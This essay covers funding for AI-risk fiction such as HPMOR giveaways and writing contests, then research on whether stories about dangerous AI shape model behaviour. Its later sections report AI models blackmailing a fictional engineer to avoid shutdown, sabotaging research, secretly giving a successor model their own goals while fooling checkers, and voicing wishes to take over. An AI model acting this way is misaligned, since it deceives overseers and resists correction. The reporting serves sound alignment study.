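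Scott Alexander, a blogger who co-wrote *AI 2027*, is angry about what he sees as Pinker's personal attacks, which Pinker denies making, but he answers Pinker's arguments first. He says his case assumes only that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense, and that there is no good reason to expect progress to stop just short of human ability. In 2022 he and Pinker had disagreed about whether larger models would get past mistakes like failing to add one trophy to two. GPT-4 could do that sum, and by the time of the letter an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This is a strong reply to anyone who expected AI to stop improving, but it doesn't settle how much a very intelligent machine could work out without doing experiments, which is the part of Pinker's objection that matters most for Yudkowsky's story.

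## What happened when funders paid for AI-risk fiction?

Scott Alexander once thought writing *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) was a poor use of Yudkowsky's time, and says he gingerly suggested as much. In a 2025 book review, quoted on a wiki's page about the story, he admits he was spectacularly wrong. Hundreds of thousands of people read it. He still meets MIT students who publicly credit an adviser with getting them into AI safety but privately admit it was the fan fiction. He thinks HPMOR probably brought Yudkowsky free labour worth a few billion dollars at the pay AI companies now offer.

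The billions are partly a joke. Dividing $3 billion by the number of extra researchers HPMOR supplied gives about $38 million each for the earlier estimate's high figure of 79, and about $176 million each for its middle figure of 17. The private confessions are more interesting, because a survey that wasn't anonymous would miss some of them.

Still, a funder who thought the true figure was even one per cent of Alexander's would want more stories like HPMOR, or at least more readers for HPMOR itself. The cheapest way to start was to give the book away.

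### Copies for olympiad contestants

The Long-Term Future Fund uses pooled donations to protect the long-run future, often from AI. In early 2019, Mikhail Yagudin of EA Russia asked it for $28,000 to give printed copies of HPMOR to about 650 contestants at the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in Saint Petersburg.

Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund who also ran LessWrong, made the case for the grant in *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019). Olympiad contestants are very clever, and most haven't yet chosen a university. He thought an engaging book that teaches scientific and quantitative thinking would help them make good decisions about their own lives and about humanity's future. He didn't know Yagudin and called the team "the weakest link in the argument", but was reassured that it was coordinating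 with the people behind a successful Russian printing of HPMOR. Mikhail Samin, who led that printing, later said that his team had nothing to do with the project.

One commenter, Morgan, objected that the fund had no evidence to support the grant. At $43 a copy, HPMOR cost much more than several books that are actually about effective altruism, and a TED talk on the subject by the philosopher Peter Singer is free. Morgan also doubted that olympiad medallists needed a lesson in reasoning, and thought a newcomer who saw the grant would lose faith in the whole movement. Others worried that contestants who disliked the book would think less of the people who sent it.

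Yagudin had a good answer about the cheaper books. The olympiad organisers had read HPMOR, and he doubted they would have agreed to hand out a book about effective altruism as a prize. Another supporter of the grant said the aim was to help contestants think independently, and that nobody should be trying to persuade them to join a movement. That aim is more attractive than recruitment, but it makes the grant almost impossible to evaluate, because a contestant who became more thoughtful would count as a success in any career. Habryka said the fund's managers had no time for proper follow-up and expected to look at results when people applied for a second grant.

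Some people suggested sending only the first 17 chapters, because a full set was four hardbacks with about 2,000 pages. Habryka preferred the full set because it would feel like a real prize and contestants could lend it to friends. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and guessed that perhaps one of them would have read the story if he had sent a link instead.

The Long-Term Future Fund didn't pay for the books. A private donor stepped in while the Centre for Effective Altruism, which had to approve the fund's grants, was still deciding, according to the fund's *April 2019* (2019) payout report. The 2020 olympiad then moved online because of the pandemic, and it isn't clear how many of the 650 contestants received a book or how many read it.

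### The Russian edition

In *I have thousands of copies of HPMOR in Russian*, Samin explains that he paid for 21,000 copies, each in three volumes, by crowdfunding from fans. The backers received 11,000 of them. In December 2022 he began offering the rest to students who had won Russian or international olympiads. Students had to fill in a form to get a copy, so he knew the recipients wanted the book, and he had their addresses.

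*No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners* reports that Samin's team could email 1,500 current and former students, including more than 60 medallists from the international olympiads in mathematics and computing. The team had also sent 2,126 copies to libraries and had 6,000 left. But the only outreach to the students had been an email telling some who were still at school about the Atlas Fellowship, a programme for talented teenagers. A couple of them became fellows. Samin thought a Russian-speaking researcher would do more good by contacting the most promising medallists than by doing most technical alignment work.

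One reader said that this "screams 'cult tactic'". Samin replied that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably humanity's most important problem, and to be able to work on it if they chose to. The objection has some force against strangers offering career calls to teenagers, but much less against mailing a novel to someone who asked for it.

Samin's impression is that nearly everyone of Russian origin in AI safety got there through HPMOR. He is not a neutral observer, but he has met many of them. Two former olympiad medallists disagreed on the Effective Altruism Forum about his plan to send fan fiction to potential researchers. One saw no value in it, while the other, who had partly come into AI safety through HPMOR, found it extremely reasonable.

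HPMOR's early readers could finish a chapter and argue about it on LessWrong the same evening, while Samin's students just received the book by mail. Some students presumably found the forum on their own, but most lacked the steps that turned a reader into a researcher.

### The Bangalore copies

In March 2024, Alexander wrote on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, about some of the proposals he had turned down in his latest grant round, in which he funded 34 of 351. One proposed giving copies of HPMOR to students in Bangalore. Alexander accepted that a surprising number of people had come in through the story, and mentioned that somebody had calculated that giving it away was extremely cost-effective. But people were furious the last time someone spent charity money on fan fiction, and he wrote, "I hate when people get angry at me."

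His reason is honest but unrelated to whether the books would work. It also shows how long the 2019 argument lasted, even though the fund never paid for those copies. When Samin asked the Effective Altruism Forum for ideas, a commenter condemned him for wasting the same $28,000, which he had never received.

Alexander suggested an impact market instead. Investors fund a project in exchange for shares in it. If the project goes well, a philanthropist buys the shares for what the results seem to be worth, and the investors can use the profit to support other charities. Alexander could pay for the HPMOR copies once somebody had shown that they did some good, without "looking like a crazy person".

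Aditya Arpitha Prasad, a PhD student at the Indian Institute of Science, ran the project. He had hoped to print 300 to 600 copies for between $4,500 and $9,000. He spent about $1,305 on 196 copies, according to *Let the kids read, we need to raise the sanity waterline*, the project's page on Manifund, the site that hosted the market. He gave out 101 at two technical universities in Delhi, where he spoke about AI risk, and planned to distribute most of the rest at a hackathon and a conference in Bangalore.

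Fewer people than he expected filled in his feedback form, and few asked for copies to pass on to friends. A few readers loved the book, but handing it out sometimes felt forced, and he closed the project, concluding that "it does not scale easily." Samin had warned him about this. In Russia, science communicators, literary critics and olympiad coaches had recommended HPMOR to students, and Samin couldn't see how anyone would get similar results without them.

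### How many careers would pay for the books?

Suppose a grant of *G* dollars buys books for *N* people, and another recruiting programme spends *C* dollars for each researcher who would not otherwise have joined the field. For the books to do as well, the share of recipients who change career because of them has to be

s = G / (N × C)

For the 2019 giveaway, *G* is $28,000 and *N* is 650. In the same round, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $25,000 to AI Safety Camp, which helps aspiring alignment researchers get started. The table uses three guesses for how many extra researchers the camp produced with the money.

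| Extra researchers from the camp's $25,000 | Cost of each | Needed among 650 book recipients | Share of recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $5,000 | 5.6 | 0.86% |
| 1 | $25,000 | 1.1 | 0.17% |
| 0.25 | $100,000 | 0.3 | 0.04% |

On the middle guess, one contestant in 580 would have to go into alignment because of the book. The estimated rate for HPMOR's ordinary readers is much lower. If we take Alexander's "hundreds of thousands" of readers as 300,000, and the story has given today's field 17 researchers it would not otherwise have had, that is one for every 18,000 readers. With the high estimate of 79 researchers, it is one for every 3,800.

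Some contestants wouldn't read the book. If half did, about one reader in 290 would have to change career. Contestants would then need to be 13 times as likely as ordinary readers to do so on the high estimate, and about 60 times on the middle one. A factor of 13 is quite believable for some of the world's best young mathematicians, many of whom were about to choose a degree. A factor of 60 is harder to believe, especially as Habryka said that HPMOR was already fairly well known at mathematical olympiads. The contestants who would have loved it most could have found it free online before the prize-giving.

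Far fewer recipients of the Russian copies need to become researchers to justify the funding, because fans had already paid for the printing. Samin puts delivery at about $5 a copy, so the books would match the camp's $25,000 per researcher if one recipient in 5,000 became a researcher because of them. He spent roughly $7,500 sending books to 1,500 students, and a single extra researcher would make that more than three times as cost-effective as the camp. This leaves out the time he and his volunteers spent on it. Prasad's copies cost less than $7 each, but he planned to ask readers whether they wanted volume two, so the copies evidently contained only part of the story.

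The fund also gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about alignment. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, estimated the cost at about 7 cents a view. At that price, one set of HPMOR costs as much as 600 views. Reading the whole story at 250 words a minute takes 44 hours. Sempere acknowledges that nobody knows whether the video views produce researchers either.

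### Prizes for new stories

Funders began paying for new fiction. *Long-Term Future Fund August 2019* lists a grant to Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, the nurse who had defended sidekicks on LessWrong, to write fiction about existential risk. In 2021, the Effective Altruism Forum held a creative writing contest for stories about the movement's ideas in general. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute asked teams to describe a good world in 2045 in which AI as capable as people had existed for at least five years. Teams had to submit a timeline and answers to set questions as well as short stories.

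AI Fables, in 2023, was more directly about AI risk. Its organisers listed ideas such as how hard it is to see inside a neural network, or how an arms race can produce a result that nobody wants. They asked for stories that would help readers understand these ideas without moralising. Judges would read only the first 6,000 words, and the organisers told writers not to worry about polish.

A contest for AI-risk fiction received between 33 and 40 entries in about two months. The prizes were $1,500, $1,000 and $500, with third prize going to one author for two stories. A writing retreat that September produced about 21 more stories and scripts.

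Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who then worked at OpenAI, won with "The King and the Golem", a story about how hard it is to justify trust in a person, a tool or a belief, and about what people lose by trusting nothing. Alexander Wales, already a well-known writer of Rationalist fiction, came second with "The Oracle and the Agent", in which people defer to a machine because it makes better decisions than they do, and its small mistakes add up to a disaster.

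Neither winner needed recruiting into the field, so the contest could have brought people in only through its readers. Wales's story wasn't public when the organisers announced the results, though they hoped to publish an anthology later. Someone who wrote short comic scripts about AI ending the world had also approached Rational Animations, a YouTube channel that would probably reach more people than any of the prizes.

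The prize money was also too small to change who writes. $3,000 across 33 to 40 entries averages $75 to $91 each, for what might be several weeks' work. A contest like this can persuade someone who already writes stories to write one about AI, but it can't pay for nine months of writing. Ngo earned 25 cents a word if he used all 6,000 words, and at that rate HPMOR would have cost $165,000.

The newest contest, the $5,000 Protopian Prize, moves away from AI risk. It starts in 2026, according to its *Seminar* announcement, and has one category for stories about AI built for the public and another for stories about democracy. In *Forget Saving the World. Tell Us What 'Better' Looks Like*, the science fiction writer Karl Schroeder, one of the judges, says the organisers are tired of dystopias and don't expect utopia. He says they want to see how people could make things somewhat better with actions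 we already know how to take. A grant in Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) paid for thousands of AI-written stories about well-behaved AI, intended mainly for AI models to learn from.

| | HPMOR | AI Fables | Protopian Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | About 660,000 words | First 6,000 words judged | 500 to 6,000 words |
| Subject | Whatever Yudkowsky liked | Ideas about AI risk | Realistic improvement |
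| First audience | Harry Potter fans | Judges, then people who followed a link | Judges |
| Who decided whether it was good | Readers, one chapter at a time | Organisers | A panel of judges |

HPMOR is 110 times as long as the longest AI Fables entries. A short story can explain one idea well, but a reader finishes it in under half an hour and has no reason to come back the next week. Yudkowsky's readers kept coming back for five years and could stop reading at any point, which was a much harsher and more useful test of his writing than a panel that has promised to read every entry.

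### Scenarios and novels from inside the field

The best-known AI stories of 2025 came from people who already worked on AI risk full time and didn't need a contest. *AI 2027* is the most deliberate of them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with a team of forecasters and Alexander, who worked on the prose. They wanted a concrete forecast that others could criticise. The story has one ending in which AI kills almost everyone and another in which people slow AI development in time.

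"AI 2027" reached an unusually wide audience for a work of its kind. US vice-president JD Vance said in a spring 2025 interview that he had read it. Nobody seems to have measured how many readers changed their minds or their jobs because of it. Putting a year in the title made the scenario feel urgent, but it also made the scenario easy for Steven Pinker to criticize as that year approached.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they expect a superintelligent AI to kill everyone. They then tell a story about a company training one called Sable, which ends with humanity gone, before calling for an international halt. The book was a bestseller with a political purpose, so the number of new researchers would be the wrong measure of its success. It would also be very hard to separate the story's effect from the argument's, because they were sold together.

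Harms wrote *Red Heart*, a thriller about a secret Chinese AI project, outside his job at MIRI, so his position was quite like Yudkowsky's in 2010. The book has been out for only about a year, and there don't seem to be any figures for its effect.

These writers could write at any length and knew the subject far better than most contest entrants. But they did not have a ready-made audience like Rowling's, and a person who picks up *AI 2027* has usually already decided to read about AI.

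### Why HPMOR is still ahead

Luck probably explains a lot. A few books sell millions of copies and most sell hardly any, and HPMOR's lead over all other fiction in the 2014 LessWrong census suggests that recruiting is just as uneven. Suppose that one story in a thousand draws a large number of people into the field. The real rate could be much higher or lower, but with this one, the chance that 61 stories, roughly what AI Fables and its retreat produced, include at least one such hit is

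1 − 0.999^61 ≈ 6%

It would take 693 stories to have an even chance of producing a second HPMOR, so we should not expect one from a contest of this size, even if its entries were as promising as the stories people write for fun. We are comparing a few dozen commissioned stories with the most successful of a huge number of unpaid ones, almost all of which have been forgotten.

Luck can't explain why HPMOR, rather than some other story, was the hit. It had a famous setting, several hundred thousand words in which to win readers over, and a forum for them to join. A contest with a 6,000-word limit can't produce anything similar, however many entries it gets.

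The evidence doesn't support another explanation, that readers are put off when they can tell a story is meant to persuade them. In the experiments, stories written to persuade worked about as well as stories written to entertain. In HPMOR, an eleven-year-old lectures people about cognitive bias for much of the book. Readers clearly put up with a message when they like the rest of the story.

The giveaways fit this explanation better, because the reader can sense that the person handing over the book has a purpose. A teenager who finds HPMOR on a fan fiction site feels that they have discovered it, while one who gets it at the end of a talk on AI risk knows why the speaker chose it. Prasad had a similar worry about offering a prize for the best reviews of the first ten chapters. He liked the idea, but was afraid that people would read the chapters as a chore to win it. His social science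 textbook had felt like a chore at school, and he found out how interesting it was only when he reread it more than a decade later.

The commissioned work may also need more time. A 17-year-old who received HPMOR in Kyiv in 2019 is now about 24 and might be starting a PhD, so it would be unfair to call that giveaway a failure by counting researchers in 2026. Readers of the AI Fables stories have had only three years. Alex Turner went from HPMOR to an alignment internship in two years, but he was already at university when he read it.

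However, a story gains an audience much sooner than it leads readers into careers. By 2014, less than five years after HPMOR's first chapter, 385 people in one census said it had brought them to LessWrong. If a prizewinning fable were on the same path, many people should be arguing about it by now, even if none of them worked in alignment yet. *AI 2027* is the only recent work to prompt anything like that much argument, and most of it is about the dates it predicts.

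Sempere noticed that the fund's grantees seemed to do much better when they had done the same kind of work before applying, often without pay. If that holds for fiction, a funder should look for a writer whose serial already has devoted readers and offer to fund the next hundred chapters. Yudkowsky would have qualified before the end of 2010, when he had 365,000 words online and most of his friends thought he should be doing something else. A grant might not have helped him, since by his own account reading the reviews was part of what slowed him down.

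## Do stories about dangerous AI change how AI models behave?

The AI in Gwern's story comes to believe that it may be Clippy, a villain it has read about. Researchers now test whether something like this can really happen. A language model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, including novels and forum posts in which AIs deceive people and seize power. Fiction that warns people about AI might therefore also give AI models examples to follow.

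In 2025, Alex Turner, the HPMOR reader who now works at Google DeepMind, argued that training a model to predict blog posts about powerful AIs with bad goals may make it more likely to adopt bad goals itself. He called this "self-fulfilling misalignment". Others call the idea hyperstition, meaning a story that helps to make itself true. Very few people study it, between one and ten full-time equivalents according to Shallow Review's *Hyperstition studies*.

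### How a model could learn a part

Companies build a chatbot in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text, whoever wrote it, so it becomes good at imitating many kinds of characters. In post-training, the company rewards it for answering as one character, a helpful AI assistant. If the AIs in its pretraining text usually lie when someone threatens to switch them off, lying may be the most likely continuation when the assistant faces the same threat.

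Stories about dangerous AI can change a model's behavior in this way only if the model applies what it has read about AIs to itself. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes a small demonstration in which researchers trained a model on lines such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

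Turner told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment is still "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real. He has noticed that AI misbehaviour often matches what people had predicted online. Those people may have been right, researchers may find only what they look for, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour.

The clearest case in a commercial model involved research rather than fiction. While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from the company's research, probably because it had been trained on the published transcripts. Thought experiments may have a similar effect. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, a critical LessWrong post, quotes three senior Anthropic employees as writing that AI assistants early in post-training sometimes express a desire to take over the world and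 make paperclips.

### Four models, four diets

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports the first controlled test of this question. It compared four language models that differed only in their training text about AI. The first was trained on ordinary web text. The second was trained on web text with most discussion of AI removed, along with stories about evil robots and similar beings. The third and fourth were trained on ordinary text plus millions of machine-written documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly (for the third model) or well (for the fourth).

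They then gave the models thousands of questions with two possible answers. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027* in which an AI is working out how to make its successor loyal to it. The model has to imagine designing its own successor and choose whether to give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own goals while fooling the people who check.

The table shows how often each model picked the bad option. The third and fourth models were trained on documents about situations very similar to those in the "article" questions, but no documents matched the "textbook" questions.

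| What the model read | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 41% |
| Ordinary text with most AI material removed | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 12% |

The documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, and most of it lasted through post-training. The fourth model was 36 percentage points better than the model with ordinary text before post-training, and 29 points better afterwards.

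The documents about badly behaved AIs did much less, raising the rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook ones. After post-training, the third model did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that more exposure to bad behaviour early on may make it easier to train away. But when they added these documents only near the end of pretraining, the rate rose to between 67% and 74%, and after post-training it was still about six points above the ordinary model's. Nobody has a good explanation for why the timing matters so much.

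The second row is the most relevant to novelists because it estimates the effect of text people have actually written. It suggests that existing writing about AI makes a model behave worse. But the filter flagged over 9% of the pretraining text, including research and news, so the result can't show how much of the harm came from fiction.

The models were also small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the researchers trained each version only once. Each article question had roughly 2,800 training documents arguing for the good answer and about as many arguing for the bad one, so training had directly covered the answers to these questions. The textbook questions make memorisation an unlikely explanation, but picking the right option in a quiz is very different from behaving well during a long task.

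### What OpenAI and Anthropic found

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through the training in mathematics, coding and reasoning that companies now give their models, but had no safety training.

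On the quiz, the three copies came out in the expected order, but the gaps were smaller. In realistic conversations, the two copies given extra documents behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the copy given none. In one test of concern for human wellbeing, the copy given documents about bad AIs did better than the one given documents about good AIs. On tasks that required tools, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. One possible explanation is that any documents about alignment make a model more attentive to it, whatever the AIs in them do.

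Anthropic is much more willing to blame stories. In 2025 it reported that Claude and other companies' models sometimes blackmailed a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Anthropic later wrote on X that it believed the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ..." according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*.

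The company's technical account, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), is more careful. It considers whether Anthropic had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concludes that the main problem was a gap in its safety training. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats, but in the blackmail test the model reads emails and acts on its own. The researchers think that in this unfamiliar position Claude treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and acts as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, Claude was more likely to sabotage cancer research when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

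They then trained a model on 14 million tokens (words or parts of words) of stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or sabotage. IFLScience reports that the result for the cancer test fell from over 65% to around 45%. Training on a larger mixture of stories and documents about the constitution cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through further training that rewarded harmless behaviour.

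The two companies' experiments differed, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's later training encouraged the same behavior as its documents, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. Anthropic's documents also described Claude's character in detail, whereas OpenAI's were about AIs in general. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether the effects of such documents survive later training.

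Anthropic's experiments are good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence for its statement on X about what caused the blackmail, because good stories might help whatever the cause. *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition* and the discussion below it suggest other causes. Claude may have been copying the many human blackmailers in its training text. In the test, Claude also learns a guilty secret about an engineer who is threatening it, so blackmail is the obvious way for the story to continue. Or its later training may have given it a weak drive for power. A commenter defended Anthropic's explanation as plausible because the experiments show that pretraining matters a good deal. That is fair, but Anthropic blamed one particular kind of text, and it hasn't published a test that isolates the effect of that text.

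*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives some support to the idea that Claude was copying humans. Researchers trained models on 6,000 stories with only human characters. The AI assistant took on the characters' preferences, even when these were shown only through body language and manner, and the effect was stronger for characters who resembled the assistant. Stories about a polite, well-informed butler who secretly despises his employer might therefore be worse for a chatbot's behavior than stories about the Terminator.

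### Novels for machines

The plan to write hopeful fiction for AI models began partly as a joke. *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, a post by AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, argued that it would be great news if bad stories made AIs bad, because a million stories about good AIs would then make them good. *Here's an Idea for You* (2025) quotes Scott Alexander, who helped write the post, as saying he thought he was joking. Aaron Silverbook then applied to Alexander's grants programme to produce such stories, and Alexander gave him $5,000.

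The proposal, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, includes a rough estimate of the cost of doubling the amount of fiction about good AIs. Silverbook supposed that a model trains on about a trillion words, of which perhaps a billion are fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of that fiction, leaving 300 million words about good AIs. A machine-written book of 100,000 words cost him a few dollars, so he could double that amount with 3,000 books for about $7,000. His example of the stories he wanted to counteract was Gwern's. The two have since worked together, as *‘fiction by AI’ tag*, a page on Gwern's website, lists a 2026 "Hyperstition AI Unslop Contest" under both their names.

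Silverbook's first batch was 5,000 novels. He explains in *Silicon Morality Plays* that the models that wrote them were bad at ending stories at the right point, so he gave them existing plots. In one novel, Huckleberry Finn has a helpful AI companion that never turns evil.

The second batch was 40,000 shorter stories about angelic beings who always help humanity, in settings such as Song dynasty China and the Great Depression. Researchers would train a model on the stories and then tell it that it was one of these beings. This idea, partly Turner's, was meant to avoid the bad reputation of AIs altogether. The models writing the stories had some trouble with principles such as "minimize existential risk", because the obvious villain was someone like Doctor Apocalypse.

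Tice and colleagues tested both kinds of story and found that neither worked nearly as well as their own short, dense documents. When told that it was one of the angelic beings, the model made bad choices less often than the model with ordinary text, but they had also removed most other AI material from its training, which helps by itself. They suspect that long stories contain too much scenery and plot, and that a small model can't easily generalize from a kind deed in a village to a decision about its own shutdown.

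Silverbook has become more pessimistic about fiction as a result. In *Special Persona Training*, he says the stories are probably too repetitive for people to enjoy and not repetitive enough for a model to learn from. He suggests trying something closer to television for toddlers. Suspense keeps people reading, but it does little for a model in training, which processes whatever its makers give it.

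Anthropic got better results with larger models and a different kind of story. Kutasov and colleagues used about 12,000 stories that narrate a character's reasoning and feelings as it sets boundaries, handles self-criticism or stays calm in a difficult conversation. Adding these to the constitution documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. They aren't sure whether the psychological content matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would be enough.

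Even so, they found a method more efficient than stories, which was to train Claude on example chats in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. Just three million tokens of these chats reduced misbehaviour, averaged over three tests, from 22% to about 1%. Anthropic has used its new methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but Kutasov and colleagues say these methods are only part of a solution. One later model, Claude Opus 4.7, still attacked a real company in one of the 2026 incidents.

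### Should people stop writing them?

By Silverbook's figures, a novel as long as HPMOR would make up less than 0.0001% of a model's training text. All the fiction about misbehaving AIs would make up about 0.07%, while Tice and colleagues added about 1%, some 14 times as much. That fiction could still be a large share of the training text about AIs, and a famous story also adds reviews, summaries and arguments. There is therefore some reason to worry about the genre as a whole, but hardly any reason for one writer to stop writing such stories.

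The AI Futures Project also thinks post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude seems to share Anthropic's concern for animal welfare, although most people who write on the internet care about it less. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, fictional documents about Claude cheating on its tasks made it cheat more, but even simple post-training removed most of the effect. A commenter on the post replied that a model may fall back on characters from its training data in situations that post-training didn't cover. Anthropic later explained the blackmail in much the same way. Post-training probably matters more in the situations it covers, but companies can't anticipate every situation.

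Even a perfect filter might not help with the danger that most worries alignment researchers. A very capable AI with a bad goal could work out why it should avoid being switched off without reading *AI 2027*. It would also still have read plenty of history in which stronger groups overpowered weaker ones.

Filtering makes more sense for technical details than for fiction. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues for removing descriptions of the security measures people use against AIs from training data. A model would then have to work out how to get around those measures, and would be more likely to make a mistake that somebody notices. Novels contain very little security research, so this argument mostly doesn't apply to them.

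If stories about dangerous AI do turn out to affect how models behave, AI companies are in the best position to deal with them. They choose the training text, and can leave stories out, label them as bad examples or add better ones. Asking writers to keep quiet would be much less effective, since the old stories would still be there, and it would leave people less able to discuss the risk or object to what the companies are doing. *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition*, by a critic of AI companies, adds that if a company trained a superhuman AI on stories about paperclip-making AI and the AI then wanted to kill everyone, the company would be to blame.
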